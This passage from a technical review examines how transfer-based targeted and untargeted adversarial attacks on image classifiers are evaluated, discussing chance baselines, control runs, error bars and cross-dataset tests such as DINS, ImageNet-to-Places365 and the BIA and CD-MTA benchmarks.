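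A similar practice from tests of ordinary targeted attacks would work well here. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports every attack for a random target class, the easiest one and the hardest one. On DINS Test 1, the equivalent figures for FDA would be 32.5%, 69.2% and 2.1%, although these pairs were selected as promising rather than drawn at random. Giving all three figures takes little more room than giving one, and would keep readers from taking 32.5% as typical, since only one of the eleven pairs, beetle (insect), is within seven points of it.

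### Hits by luck

A perturbation that merely confuses the victim still hits the target sometimes. A DINS victim has 15 classes, so a misclassified image must land in one of 14 wrong ones. If errors spread evenly, the target would receive $1/14$, or 7.1%, of them. For an error rate $e$, the chance rate would then be

$$c_{\text{even}} = \frac{e}{14}.$$

FDA's error rate for large-vehicle (boat) in Test 1 is 59.9%, which gives a chance rate of 4.3%. The attack scores 2.1%, so targeting large-vehicle through the boat class does worse than chance. For dog-any, two of the 14 wrong classes count as hits, so the chance rate doubles to $2e/14$. This assumes that no starting image shows a terrier or a retriever. A tester who uses the same rule should exclude both classes from the starting images, because turning a terrier into a retriever doesn't change the image's concept.

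Some papers use a cruder baseline. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), which is mainly about speech recognition, includes a CIFAR-10 experiment. It takes 10% as the success rate of a model that answers at random, and concludes that transfer has disappeared once an attack's success rate falls to that level. The same rule would give $1/15$, or 6.7%, for DINS. That baseline is too high, because a victim that answered at random would get 93% of its images wrong, while the DINS victims get between 24% and 76% wrong. Dividing the observed error rate by 14 avoids this problem.

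If errors spread evenly across classes, 7.1% of them would land on the target. Only 3 of the 42 combinations of pair and attack fall below that rate: both attacks on large-vehicle (boat) in Test 1, and TMIM on big-game (dog-retriever). But errors don't spread evenly, so this comparison makes the attacks look more successful than they are.

#### Classes that attract errors

The clearest evidence comes from universal perturbations, in which the attacker adds one fixed pattern to every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed such patterns without choosing a target class, then recorded which labels GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, gave to the perturbed images from each ImageNet class. Most classes ended up in a few "dominant labels". They hypothesize that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so a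 perturbation in almost any direction is likely to move an image into one of them. *FG-UAP* (2022) found the same effect with a different way of computing the pattern. It measures the effect as the share of all predictions that fall in the $k$ most common classes, a statistic that would be easy to add to a DINS table.

TMIM and FDA compute a new perturbation for every image, so the starting image may matter more for them. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues examined 289,244 adversarial examples that had transferred between models with the same 1,000 classes. In 71% of cases, the wrong answer was one of the victim's five most likely classes for the clean image. Among examples made from pictures of dogs and other canines, 84.6% were classified as another canine class. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the attack stopped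 as soon as the label changed, and the first new label is usually the nearest class. Even so, when the starting images include classes similar to the target, some of them are likely to be misclassified as the target without the attacker steering them there. In DINS Test 1, for example, the starting images for "beetle" include butterflies and crabs.

Clothing (instrument) looks like a case of attraction. The simplest explanation is that the victims classify a certain set of images as clothing under almost any disturbance, whichever proxy the attacker uses. Clothing receives 32% of TMIM's errors, more than four times the even share, and 21% of FDA's, but these shares alone don't show that guitars and cellos are a decent proxy for coats and suits. FDA makes the victims misclassify 17.7 percentage points more images than TMIM does, but only 0.9 points more land on clothing. In Test 2, the gap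 in error rate is 16.6 points, yet FDA scores slightly fewer hits than TMIM, the only such case among the 21 pairs. For most other pairs, FDA scores several times as many hits as TMIM.

That explanation needs a test, and the even-spread formula can't provide one.

### Control runs

The chance rate asks how often the victim would output the target class if the attacker had requested something else. A tester can measure this directly. Let $R(t \mid r)$ be the share of attacked images that the victim assigns to class $t$ when the attacker requests class $r$. The targeted success rate for $t$ is $R(t \mid t)$, and the chance rate is the average over a set $Q$ of other requests:

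$$c(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{r \in Q} R(t \mid r).$$

Suppose ten other requests send an average of 7% of images to "clothing". FDA's 8.9% would then be only 1.9 points above the baseline, and instruments would be nearly useless as a proxy. If the other requests sent only 1% to "clothing", almost all of the 8.9% would be due to the attack. Each comparison has to leave out starting images of both $t$ and $r$, since an image that already shows clothing can't be misclassified as clothing.

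This control requires no new perturbations. The tester already runs every altered image through every victim to score the eleven Test 1 pairs. If the scoring script saves the class the victim outputs as well as whether it was a hit, the results for ten pairs serve as the control for the eleventh. The only drawback is a results table with 15 columns instead of two.

A strong attack leaves few stray images to land on any other class, which lowers the control. FDA with the spaniel proxy makes the victims misclassify 75.4% of images, and 69.2% land on a dog, so at most 6.2% can land on all other wrong classes combined. The tester should therefore also compare the fraction of stray errors, those that miss class $r$, that fall on $t$. If about 32% of TMIM's stray errors fall on clothing under most requests, clothing attracts errors regardless of which class the attacker requests.

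The 6.2% is an upper limit on how many images can end up as "snake" when the attacker targets a dog. When the attacker targets a snake through the lizard class, 56.5% do. The 54.1% for "big-cat" is also far above the limit, so the victims' bias towards those classes can't by itself explain the best pairs' results. Controls matter most for weak pairs such as "clothing" at 8.9%, which is too close to the limit to rule out that explanation, and beetle (spider) at 5.7%, which is below it.

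Random noise is a second control. The tester adds noise within the same 16/255 limit and records the victims' predictions, which shows how many of TMIM's errors, about 27% of images, any disturbance would have caused. That share could be considerable. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) applied simple noise and contrast changes to 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven models all classified correctly, and about half of the photographs changed class on at least one model. Their limit was 38/255, more than twice the usual one, and a photograph counted if any of the seven models misclassified it, so the figure for one victim at 16/255 would be much lower. Noise is a weaker control than a different request because it lacks the structure of an attack and may favour different classes. It can therefore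 support a claim about the error rate but not one about targeted success.

#### One target through two proxies

The DINS results contain a control of this kind by accident. In Test 1, Inkawhich and colleagues target "large-vehicle" through two proxies, keeping the victims, starting classes and attack the same. The attack scores 65.3% through small-vehicle and 2.1% through boat. If the victims tended to label any disturbed image "large-vehicle", boat would have scored well too. The control is strict because the victims label many clean photographs of boats "large-vehicle", which should have raised boat's score. Test 2 repeats the pattern, with 44.8% through train and 6.3% through boat.

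"Beetle" gives a similar contrast, at 32.0% through insect and 5.7% through spider, but "crab" scores almost the same through fish (25.0%) and turtle (25.1%). With either proxy, about 40% of FDA's errors are "crab", and the VGG-19 is the easiest victim, followed by the DenseNet-169. Perhaps fish and turtle are equally good proxies, since all three classes include animals photographed in or near water. Or perhaps the victims tend to output "crab" when an image no longer resembles any familiar class. The limit from the dog-any run shows that they don't default to "crab" under every request, but it can't exclude a weaker effect. The saved outputs for monkey (mustelids) would be worth checking, because FDA causes errors on 63.4% of images there and only 13.7% hit the target, so almost half of all the images end up in other wrong classes.

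In a shared-label test, the surrogate's answer is also informative. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2023) separates cases where both models make the same mistake from cases where they make different ones. Models with no classes in common can't make the same mistake, so the closest equivalent is to record whether the surrogate assigned the altered image to the proxy class. This could show whether boat failed as a proxy because the perturbations never made the surrogate classify images as boats, or because they did but had no effect on the victims. The DINS tables don't include this information.

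### The starting image

Each score in the DINS table is an average over starting images from every victim class except the target, but success varies widely between starting classes. For snake (lizard), FDA succeeds on 84% of monkey images and 32% of clothing images, averaged over the six victims. For beetle (insect), it succeeds on 51% of terrier images and 16% of fungus images. Inkawhich and colleagues note that no starting class is best for every pair, and suggest that the clean image's features interact with the target's in ways they did not foresee.

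Similarity between the starting class and the target doesn't explain the DINS figures. The starting images for "beetle" include butterflies and crabs, which share jointed legs and hard bodies with beetles, but terriers do better than either. The monkey and snake pairing doesn't fit either, since the two animals aren't much alike. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) assumes that similarity matters in shared-label tests, with the example that a cat is easier to turn into a dog than into an aeroplane. It reports that its results fluctuate a good deal when targets are chosen at random.

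An attacker who can choose the starting photograph can do much better than the average, so the 56.5% for snake (lizard) understates what such an attacker could achieve, while an attacker who must alter one particular photograph may do much worse. The two tests also use different starting classes, which is another reason their averages can differ. Attacks start from monkeys, terriers and retrievers only in Test 1, and from birds, fish and house cats only in Test 2. Eight super-classes are on the victims' side in both tests: snake, big-cat, large-vehicle, big-game, clothing, computer, fungus and sports-ball. The tester could score both tests on images from those eight alone, using existing perturbations. For large-vehicle (boat), this would leave seven starting classes and show whether the rise from 2.1% to 6.3% remains.

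### How precise the scores are

Each combination of pair and victim uses about 3,300 attacked images. Treating these as a random sample, one can use the standard error of a proportion, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing beside every score in tests of language models:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.87 percentage points for $n = 3{,}300$. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 1.7 points either way. At $p = 0.021$, the interval is half a point either way. Averaging over six victims can't widen the interval and probably narrows it a little, but the victims are tested on nearly the same images, so they don't count as six independent samples.

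More images would therefore add little. Many transfer studies use only 1,000. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of that size from their photographs and found that transfer success could differ by up to 12.5 points between the highest and lowest samples. Ordinary sampling error accounts for nearly all of this gap, although they present it as a warning about individual images. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the extremes of 10,000 draws usually lie almost four standard errors to either side, or about 12 points apart. A single sample will rarely fall near either extreme.

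The differences within the DINS table are much larger, and the choice of pair is by far the largest source of variation. FDA's targeted success in Test 1 varies by 67 points between pairs. It also varies between victims for a single pair, from 48.8% on the ResNet-152 to 83.4% on the DenseNet-169 for large-vehicle (small-vehicle). Averaged over all eleven pairs, though, the six victims range only from 27.2% to 39.3%.

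#### Counting pairs

The right width for the error bars depends on the claim. If the claim is that FDA turns pictures into "snake" on these victims through the lizard class, the sample is the images, and an error bar of 1.7 points is right. If the claim is about class splits of this kind, the sample is the eleven pairs in Test 1. Statisticians call the group of images from each pair a cluster. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) makes the same distinction, explaining that a standard error that ignores clusters is wrong when the clusters in the data are a sample from a larger population of clusters.

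The comparison between the two tests shows how much this matters. Pooling all the images gives 36,300 in Test 1 and 33,000 in Test 2. On that count, the gap between the means is 11.4 points with an interval of 0.7 points either way, and the result looks beyond doubt. Now take each pair as one observation. The standard deviation between pairs is 24.8 points in Test 1 and 14.7 in Test 2, so the standard error of the gap is

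$$\sqrt{\frac{24.8^2}{11} + \frac{14.7^2}{10}} \approx 8.8.$$

The interval then runs from −6 to 29 points. It includes zero, so these pairs don't establish that Test 2 is harder on average. The standard error of the Test 1 mean grows about thirtyfold, from 0.25 to 7.5 points. In Miller's examples, where several questions refer to the same passage, the correction increases the standard error at most about threefold.

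Even this interval is only a rough guide. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against normal-approximation intervals like this one with fewer than a few hundred datapoints, and here there are only ten or eleven pairs. The pairs also aren't a random draw, and several share a target. Reporting every pair, as Inkawhich and colleagues do, is better than relying on a mean with an error bar.

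Comparing two attacks is easier, because both are tested on the same pairs. Miller recommends taking the difference on each item and then averaging, which cancels out differences in difficulty between items. FDA has the higher targeted success in 20 of the 21 pairs, so its lead doesn't depend on a few easy targets. Those targets do affect the size of the lead, which ranges from under one point for clothing (instrument) to 59 points for large-vehicle (small-vehicle) in Test 1.

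A new test could get more information from the same number of perturbations by spreading them over more pairs. With $m$ pairs, $n$ images per pair and a standard deviation $\tau$ between pairs, the standard error of the mean is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + p(1-p)/n}{m}}.$$

With eleven pairs of 3,300 images each, the uncertainty in the average across pairs is 7.5 points. If the spread between pairs stayed the same, 110 pairs of 330 images each would reduce it to 2.4 points with the same 36,300 perturbations. Each DINS environment has 225 possible pairs, which is enough. With 330 images, the interval for a single pair widens to at most 5.4 points either way, still narrow enough to distinguish a pair scoring 65% from one scoring 2%.

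## Pairing two different datasets

Both halves of a DINS environment come from ImageNet. The same people collected the photographs in the same way, every model has 15 classes, and every class merges five ImageNet categories. An attacker outside the laboratory is unlikely to have a surrogate that matches the victim this closely. Pairing two datasets changes the source of the images, the number of classes and their granularity all at once. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are mostly objects and animals, while Places365 has 365 kinds of scene, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, has one class for each of the ten digits. A dataset pair also takes little work to build, because the tester can often download both models instead of training them.

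The tester has less control over a dataset pair than over a class split, where they decide which concepts fall on each side. Two datasets may share images or classes. STL-10's images come from ImageNet, and both ImageNet and CUB-200-2011, a collection of 200 bird species, have a class for the indigo bunting. The tester also can't vary one difference between pairs while holding the others fixed. If an attack scores 60% on one pair and 6% on another, the cause could be the photographs, their resolution, the number of classes or the quality of the victim model.

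### ImageNet to Places365

Alongside DINS, Inkawhich and colleagues ran a large targeted test that paired ImageNet with Places365. The attacker holds three public ImageNet classifiers (a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a VGG-16) and computes each perturbation on all three together. The victims are three public Places365 classifiers (an 18-layer Wide ResNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161). The perturbation limit and number of iterations are the same as in DINS, and FDA's layers are again chosen without using the victims.

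They used the class correspondence matrix to pick twenty promising pairs of target and proxy classes. In eight pairs, both datasets contain the target class, and in the other twelve, the proxy is a related ImageNet class. For each pair, they attacked 5,000 random images from the Places365 validation set, all of which the victims had classified correctly. The table gives the error rate and the targeted success rate, in percent, averaged over the three victims.

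| Target (proxy) | In both datasets? | TMIM, error / targeted | FDA, error / targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| shoe shop | yes | 58.0 / 3.5 | 94.8 / 80.8 |
| fountain | yes | 60.2 / 8.9 | 91.0 / 71.4 |
| carousel | yes | 63.5 / 4.9 | 93.7 / 63.0 |
| volcano | yes | 54.1 / 0.7 | 79.5 / 32.2 |
| boathouse | yes | 55.3 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 30.6 |
| bookstore | yes | 56.9 / 2.4 | 90.4 / 29.6 |
| butcher shop | yes | 59.3 / 1.5 | 90.1 / 21.3 |
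| barn | yes | 58.1 / 2.0 | 85.1 / 20.9 |
| campsite (mountain tent) | no | 56.0 / 2.0 | 88.9 / 59.5 |
| bedchamber (four-poster) | no | 63.7 / 10.2 | 92.0 / 55.3 |
| deep ocean (coral reef) | no | 58.2 / 3.0 | 86.2 / 37.3 |
| amusement arcade (slot machine) | no | 62.7 / 5.1 | 92.7 / 34.9 |
| railroad track (freight car) | no | 58.1 / 1.9 | 80.4 / 28.7 |
| baseball field (ballplayer) | no | 54.2 / 0.1 | 76.6 / 22.0 |
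| jail cell (prison) | no | 53.4 / 1.9 | 77.2 / 19.5 |
| church (altar) | no | 62.3 / 0.6 | 93.4 / 14.1 |
| florist's shop (daisy) | no | 55.8 / 0.1 | 81.4 / 13.1 |
| playground (swing) | no | 58.9 / 1.8 | 75.6 / 12.9 |
| lighthouse (beacon) | no | 54.1 / 0.5 | 76.3 / 12.7 |
| hot spring (geyser) | no | 53.2 / 0.1 | 83.7 / 6.6 |

FDA's targeted success averages 43.7% on the eight classes found in both datasets and 26.4% on the other twelve. TMIM averages 3.1% and 2.3%. Having the target class in the surrogate seems to help FDA, but the size of the 17-point gap is uncertain. If each pair counts as one observation, its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 37 points. A shared class name also doesn't guarantee high success. FDA reaches "barn" and "butcher shop" only about a fifth of the time, and it does better on the mountain tent and the four-poster, which aren't Places365 classes, than on five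 of the eight shared classes.

The ResNet-50 victim is the hardest to steer, averaging 27.6% over the twenty pairs, compared with 35.8% for the Wide ResNet and 36.6% for the DenseNet-161. One of the three surrogates is also a ResNet-50, so sharing an architecture with the victim gave the attacker no visible advantage.

FDA's average error rate is at least 75% for every pair, but the victim models would probably make some of these errors without an attack. A Places365 classifier has to distinguish a bedchamber from a bedroom and from a hotel room, and public Places365 models classify only a little over half of their test photographs correctly. Even under TMIM, which almost never reaches its target, the victims misclassify 53% to 64% of images. Inkawhich and colleagues don't report a random-noise control, so the attack's own share of these errors is unknown.

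The targeted scores are harder to attribute to general misclassification. If errors were spread evenly over the 364 wrong classes, only about 0.2% of images would land on the target. FDA's weakest result, for "hot spring", is nearly thirty times that. TMIM's 0.1% for the florist's shop, the hot spring and the baseball field is no better than an even spread. However, all twenty pairs came from the strongest relationships in the matrix, and the tests left out the other 345 or so Places365 classes.

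### Four-posters and bedchambers

The ImageNet class "four-poster" and the Places365 class "bedchamber" count as non-overlapping because their names differ. But most photographs of a four-poster bed show a bedroom, and the same photograph could correctly have both labels, because ImageNet labels an object and Places365 labels the place around it. This can't happen in DINS, where a lizard is never also a snake. Places365 also has an ordinary "bedroom" class, and a grand bed may be one of the main things that lead a classifier to predict "bedchamber" instead.

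TMIM's results support this reading. Its 10.2% for this pair is its best score of the twenty, higher than its score on any of the eight classes that the surrogate has. An attack that depends on the surrogate's class boundaries should do well when the proxy and the target are nearly the same class in practice. So although the two classes have different names, and one is an object and the other a room, their images probably show much the same things.

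Seven other pairs have the same structure: tent and campsite, slot machine and arcade, freight car and track, ballplayer and field, altar and church, daisy and florist's shop, and swing and playground. Their rates range from 12.9% to 59.5%, so putting a typical object into a scene doesn't always work. Some objects are also more closely tied to their scenes than others, since most campsites have a tent but a daisy is only a small part of a florist's shop.

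In two more of the twelve pairs, the names are close to synonyms. The full ImageNet label for "beacon" includes the word "lighthouse", and prisons contain jail cells. Moving these two pairs into the shared group changes FDA's means to 38.2% and 28.4%, which shrinks the gap from 17 points to 10. Moving bedchamber as well widens it to 14. The measured benefit of a shared class therefore depends a good deal on which pairs are counted as shared. Lighthouse is the second-worst of all twenty targets, at 12.7%, even though the surrogates have a class for the same thing.

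Running the four-poster photographs through the victim and the bedchamber photographs through the surrogates would settle such cases better than consulting a dictionary. If the victim usually answers "bedchamber" and the surrogates usually answer "four-poster", the models have effectively learned one class under two names. If the victim labels most four-posters "bedchamber" but the surrogates rarely recognise a four-poster in a bedchamber, the proxy covers only part of the target. The tester will already know how often the victim labels four-posters "bedchamber" from building the correspondence matrix.

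### Untargeted attacks across datasets

An untargeted attack doesn't need a proxy class, and researchers tried dataset pairs on untargeted attacks first. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a generator to perturb any image in one pass. A fixed classifier scores the generator's attempts. If $a$ and $a'$ are that classifier's raw scores for the clean and the altered image, and $y$ is the clean image's class, the generator tries to raise

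$$-\log \frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}.$$

This loss grows when the score for $y$ falls relative to its starting point, not just when the score is low. Generators trained with it on paintings, using a ResNet-152 as the surrogate, changed a VGG-16's prediction on 87.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 79.2% when trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

The paper is best known for success rates of about 99% from generators trained on paintings and comics. The surrogates and victims were all ImageNet classifiers, so these are shared-label tests if an attack is judged by its surrogate's training data. The 99.0% rate is for transfer from a VGG-16 to the closely related VGG-19. The same generator changed a ResNet-152's prediction on 47.9% of images.

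One experiment pairs two datasets. The surrogate is CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and the victims are ImageNet classifiers. Each cell below gives the percentages of images whose predicted class changed for a VGG-19, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, in that order.

| Limit | Random noise | Generator trained on X-rays | Generator trained on comics |
|---|---|---|---|
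| 10/255 | 23.6 / 18.1 / 17.1 | 40.8 / 22.0 / 20.5 | 48.5 / 33.7 / 31.8 |
| 16/255 | 33.8 / 25.8 / 23.3 | 62.1 / 34.5 / 31.8 | 67.8 / 51.8 / 50.4 |
| 32/255 | 61.1 / 47.2 / 39.9 | 88.1 / 62.2 / 59.5 | 87.9 / 71.9 / 71.9 |

At 10/255, the X-ray generator beats noise by only about four percentage points on two of the three victims. The paper's conclusion cites success rates of about 88% and 72% for attacks without knowledge of the victim's data, but those rates are for the 32/255 limit, where noise alone changes between 40% and 61% of predictions. Even this pair may not be fully separate, because CheXNet's developers started its training from ImageNet weights.

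The supplement also describes an experiment in which Naseer and colleagues divided ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes and trained a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 on them from scratch. They found that the relative loss transferred to unseen classes better than cross-entropy did. This experiment came two years before DINS, but it used an untargeted attack and did not control which classes went into each set.

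#### From ImageNet to seven other datasets

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) reversed the direction in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*. They argue that an attacker would sensibly start from ImageNet, which is large and has many trained models, and attack the victim model whatever it classifies. Their attack, BIA, trains a generator on ImageNet to minimize the cosine similarity between the surrogate's middle-layer features for the altered image and those for the clean image, using no class labels in the loss.

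"Beyond ImageNet Attack" (BIA) uses seven victim datasets, and later papers have mostly kept the same set. Four have broad classes and low-resolution images. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain animals and vehicles, CIFAR-100 has 100 everyday categories, and SVHN has digits. The other three, CUB-200-2011, Stanford Cars and FGVC Aircraft, require a classifier to identify the exact bird species, car model or aircraft variant. The table shows the victim models' accuracy, in percent, before and after an attack with plain BIA, using a VGG-16 surrogate and a perturbation limit of 10/255. The figures for each of the last three datasets are averages over three victim models.

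| Victim's dataset | Classes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.8 | 57.4 | 39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 74.3 | 22.5 | 70 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 77.6 | 69.5 | 10 |
| SVHN | 10 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 6 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 | 86.9 | 47.9 | 45 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 93.6 | 59.9 | 36 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 100 | 92.1 | 45.4 | 51 |

The last column is one minus the ratio of the two accuracies. It slightly understates the error rate, because an attack occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one. The values range from 6% to 70% with the same generator and surrogate, so an average over the seven datasets describes none of them well. The number of classes explains at most part of this range, since the values differ among CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN, which each have ten classes.

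Two variants of BIA show that different pairs pose different problems. One randomly changes the brightness and contrast of the training images, because the datasets differ in these. The pixel values in ImageNet, for example, vary about twice as much as those in SVHN. This variant lowered average accuracy on the four broad datasets from 59.9% to 57.3%. The other variant gives more weight to the parts of the image where the surrogate's features are strongest on average. It barely changed accuracy on the broad datasets but cut average accuracy on the three specialised ones from 51.1% to 40.7%. With a DenseNet-169 surrogate, this variant cut average accuracy on the specialised datasets to 20.8%.

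Those specialised victims probably depended on ImageNet. CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species, and a network trained from random weights would have difficulty reaching 87% accuracy with so few. The training method Zhang and colleagues used for these victims normally starts with a network already trained on ImageNet. If they followed that practice, the victim had different classes from the surrogate but retained features learned from the surrogate's dataset, which could directly help a feature-space attack.

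#### Victims trained from scratch

Li, Wu and colleagues closed this gap in *CDTA* (2023). They trained all sixteen victim models from random weights, using four architectures on each of four datasets: Comic Books (86 classes), Oxford 102 Flower, BIRDS-400 and Food-101. The surrogate is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels, by matching two altered copies of the same picture. The attack pushes the image's features away from their clean values at several layers, using the same relative distance as FDA's second term. It also pushes them away at the network's output.

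At 16/255, CDTA's average success rate was 94.2% on Food-101, 83.8% on Comic Books, 81.6% on BIRDS-400 and 27.8% on the flower dataset. Naseer and colleagues' generator, the best of the older attacks in this test, scored 88.5%, 74.4%, 57.4% and 21.3% on the same datasets. So untargeted attacks can succeed across datasets without inherited weights, although success again depends heavily on the pair. Food-101 and the flower dataset have almost the same number of classes, yet CDTA's success rate differs by 66 points between them. The paper doesn't give the victims' accuracy on clean images, which might have helped explain the gap.

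Li and colleagues suggest that training without labels suits a surrogate because it keeps the model from overfitting to one set of classes, but in their ablation a label-free surrogate beat an ordinary classifier only after they also changed the training pictures. On BIRDS-400, the attack averages 65% with an ordinary ImageNet classifier as the surrogate and 18% with a network trained by the standard label-free method. It reaches 82% when they alter the colours of the label-free network's training pictures less strongly and add a step that removes fine detail.

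#### Work since 2025

*NAT* (2025) trains generators to disturb individual neurons of the surrogate and tests them on the same bird, car and aircraft datasets. Average accuracy over nine victims falls from 90.8% to 40.9%, compared with 50.9% for plain BIA and 70.7% for the 2019 generator. The paper also reports 18.0% with 10 queries per image and 12.4% with 40, but these results don't measure transfer alone, because the attacker can try several versions of an image and keep one that works.

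The 40.9% is also less of an advance than it looks, because it is compared only with plain BIA. Three years earlier, in 2022, BIA's attention variant had already brought what seem to be the same nine victims down to 40.7%. The surrogate was probably the same too, since the two papers report closely matching figures for plain BIA.

*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) also uses the seven datasets. It replaces the surrogate classifier with two vision transformers trained without labels. DINO captures an object's overall structure, and MAE captures its local texture. Using both was the most reliable overall, though DINO alone did better against one of the car classifiers. This extends CDTA's result to a newer kind of surrogate, but the victim models named in these dataset-pair tests are still convolutional networks.

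### Targeted attacks on the seven datasets

Gonçalves and colleagues later tested targeted attacks on the same seven datasets, using three ImageNet surrogates. Their generator, CD-MTA, takes an example photograph of the target class. The table gives the lowest and highest targeted success rates, in percent, over all combinations of surrogate and victim. The last column gives the highest average that a generator could reach if it ignored the requested class, as explained below.

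| Victim's dataset | CD-MTA | GAKer | CGNC | Most without using the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 5.9–12.8 | 0.5–1.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 4.8–18.7 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 5.3–21.1 | 0.6–1.2 | 1.7–1.8 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.9–4.3 | 0.8–0.9 | 0.9–1.0 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.0–13.1 | 3.6–5.0 | 8.5–9.9 | 11.1 |
| STL-10 | 5.8–6.7 | 3.9–4.8 | 9.8–10.4 | 11.1 |
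| SVHN | 15.7–19.3 | 2.0–2.8 | 9.8–9.9 | 11.1 |

On CUB, CD-MTA's worst score is nearly twelve times what a generator could get without using the target photograph. Training it with all three surrogates together raised its success rates on the specialised datasets by as much as 4.4 points. The success rates are modest, but they can't be luck. Results on the ten-class datasets need more careful interpretation. STL-10 looks like a failure, since its success rates of 5.8% to 6.7% are below the 10% expected from picking a class at random.

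#### Whether an image's own class counts

Whether 10% is the right comparison depends on which targets the tester allows. Suppose the generator ignores the request, so the victim gives the same answer for a picture whichever of the $K$ classes the attacker asks for. If the tester requests every class in turn, including the picture's own, exactly one request matches the answer. The score is then

$$c_{\text{own class included}} = \frac{1}{K},$$

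whatever the error rate $e$. A perturbation that did nothing at all would score 10% on a ten-class dataset. If the tester leaves out the picture's own class, a request can match only when the victim is wrong, and the score becomes the even-spread chance rate used for DINS:

$$c_{\text{own class excluded}} = \frac{e}{K-1}.$$

With ten classes, this can't exceed $1/9$, or 11.1%, even if the victim gets every image wrong.

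According to the supplement, Gonçalves and colleagues always draw the image and the target photograph from different classes, so the second formula applies. CD-MTA's scores of 5.8% and 6.7% on STL-10 would match chance only if the victim misclassified about 52% and 60% of the images, respectively. They don't report those error rates, but BIA, with a smaller perturbation, made what appears to be the same victim misclassify only about 10% of images. CD-MTA is therefore probably above chance on STL-10, even though it scores below 10%.

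The lower end of the range is above zero, though, because the protocol doesn't remove images that the victim gets wrong before the attack. The STL-10 classifier gets 22.4% of clean images wrong, and those mistakes alone would give a score of 2.5% if they were spread evenly over the nine incorrect classes. Reporting the error rate, or scoring the clean images the same way, would show how much of the score comes from CD-MTA.

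The SVHN results are clearer. All three exceed 11.1%, so the target photograph must have influenced the victim model's predictions. This is surprising if transfer depends on concept overlap, because ImageNet has no digit classes but does have classes similar to most of STL-10's animals and vehicles. It may be because CD-MTA copies features position by position and SVHN pictures all have the digit in the middle. Shifting the target digit towards a corner would test this.

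CGNC's scores look odd under the stated protocol. To score 9.8% on SVHN without using the target, it would have to make the victim misclassify about 88% of images, while BIA caused errors on only 6%. On six of the seven datasets, CGNC scores close to $1/K$, which is what a generator that ignored the target would get if targets could include each picture's own class. CGNC takes a class name instead of a photograph, so its targets may have been drawn differently. If they were, its higher score on STL-10 isn't evidence of a better attack, and its scores can't be compared directly with those of the other two methods.

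### The leakage charge

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that earlier "cross-domain" targeted attacks weren't really cross-domain because, although the generators trained on images from other sources, such as paintings, a classifier trained on the victim's dataset scored their outputs. They call this data leakage and say it affects five earlier methods, including the 2019 generator (which they call CD-AP), two later generators (TTP and CGNC), and the original FDA.

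The description of CD-AP's 99% results is right, but Naseer and colleagues do disclose the arrangement. Of the three settings they list, most of the results belong to the one they call "black-box", where the attacker has a model trained on the same distribution as the victim. Only the CheXNet experiment belongs to the "cross-domain black-box" setting, where the attacker has no such model and doesn't know the label space. The abstract blurs the two settings by giving the 99% as its example of fooling networks "trained on entirely different domains". The definition of the black-box setting adds to the confusion, because it also states that the attacker has no knowledge of the victim's data distribution.

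Gonçalves and colleagues' criticism of CD-AP is inaccurate in two details. They write that it computes its loss from ground-truth labels, but the 2019 method can use the classifier's own predictions on clean images instead. An ImageNet classifier's predictions still carry what it learned from ImageNet, so the leak remains. CD-AP is also a weak example of a failed targeted cross-domain attack, because although the paper gives a loss for targeted attacks, its main comparisons and its one true dataset pair are untargeted.

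The case against TTP and CGNC rests on the CD-MTA paper, which says that both use all the images of the "unknown" dataset to learn what each target class looks like. If so, the attacker has the victim's data as well as a model trained on it, and a high score can't show transfer to a private dataset. Whether this is leakage or an ordinary shared-label test depends on what the attacker is supposed to have. The first FDA paper openly gave the attacker the victim's task and the ImageNet training set, so it is unfair to list its attack among those that use data the attacker supposedly lacks.

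Papers also sometimes overstate the data an attack needs. Li and colleagues exclude the DINS attack from their comparison because they say it needs some data from the victim's domain, but its correspondence matrix requires access only to the victim, not to the victim's dataset. By contrast, in their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues still describe the 2019 generator as going from paintings or cartoons to ImageNet. They mention a pretrained classifier, but not that it had usually been trained on ImageNet.

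CD-MTA avoids the leak it describes, since neither its surrogates nor its generator was trained on any of the seven victim datasets. Its bird, car and aircraft victims may have the opposite problem, because they use the same three architectures as BIA's victims and may also have started from ImageNet weights. The highest targeted score in the table, 21.1%, is against one of the aircraft victims. Testing CD-MTA against victims trained from scratch, as Li and colleagues did for untargeted attacks, would show how much of its success depends on inherited weights.

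## Comparing attacks across environments

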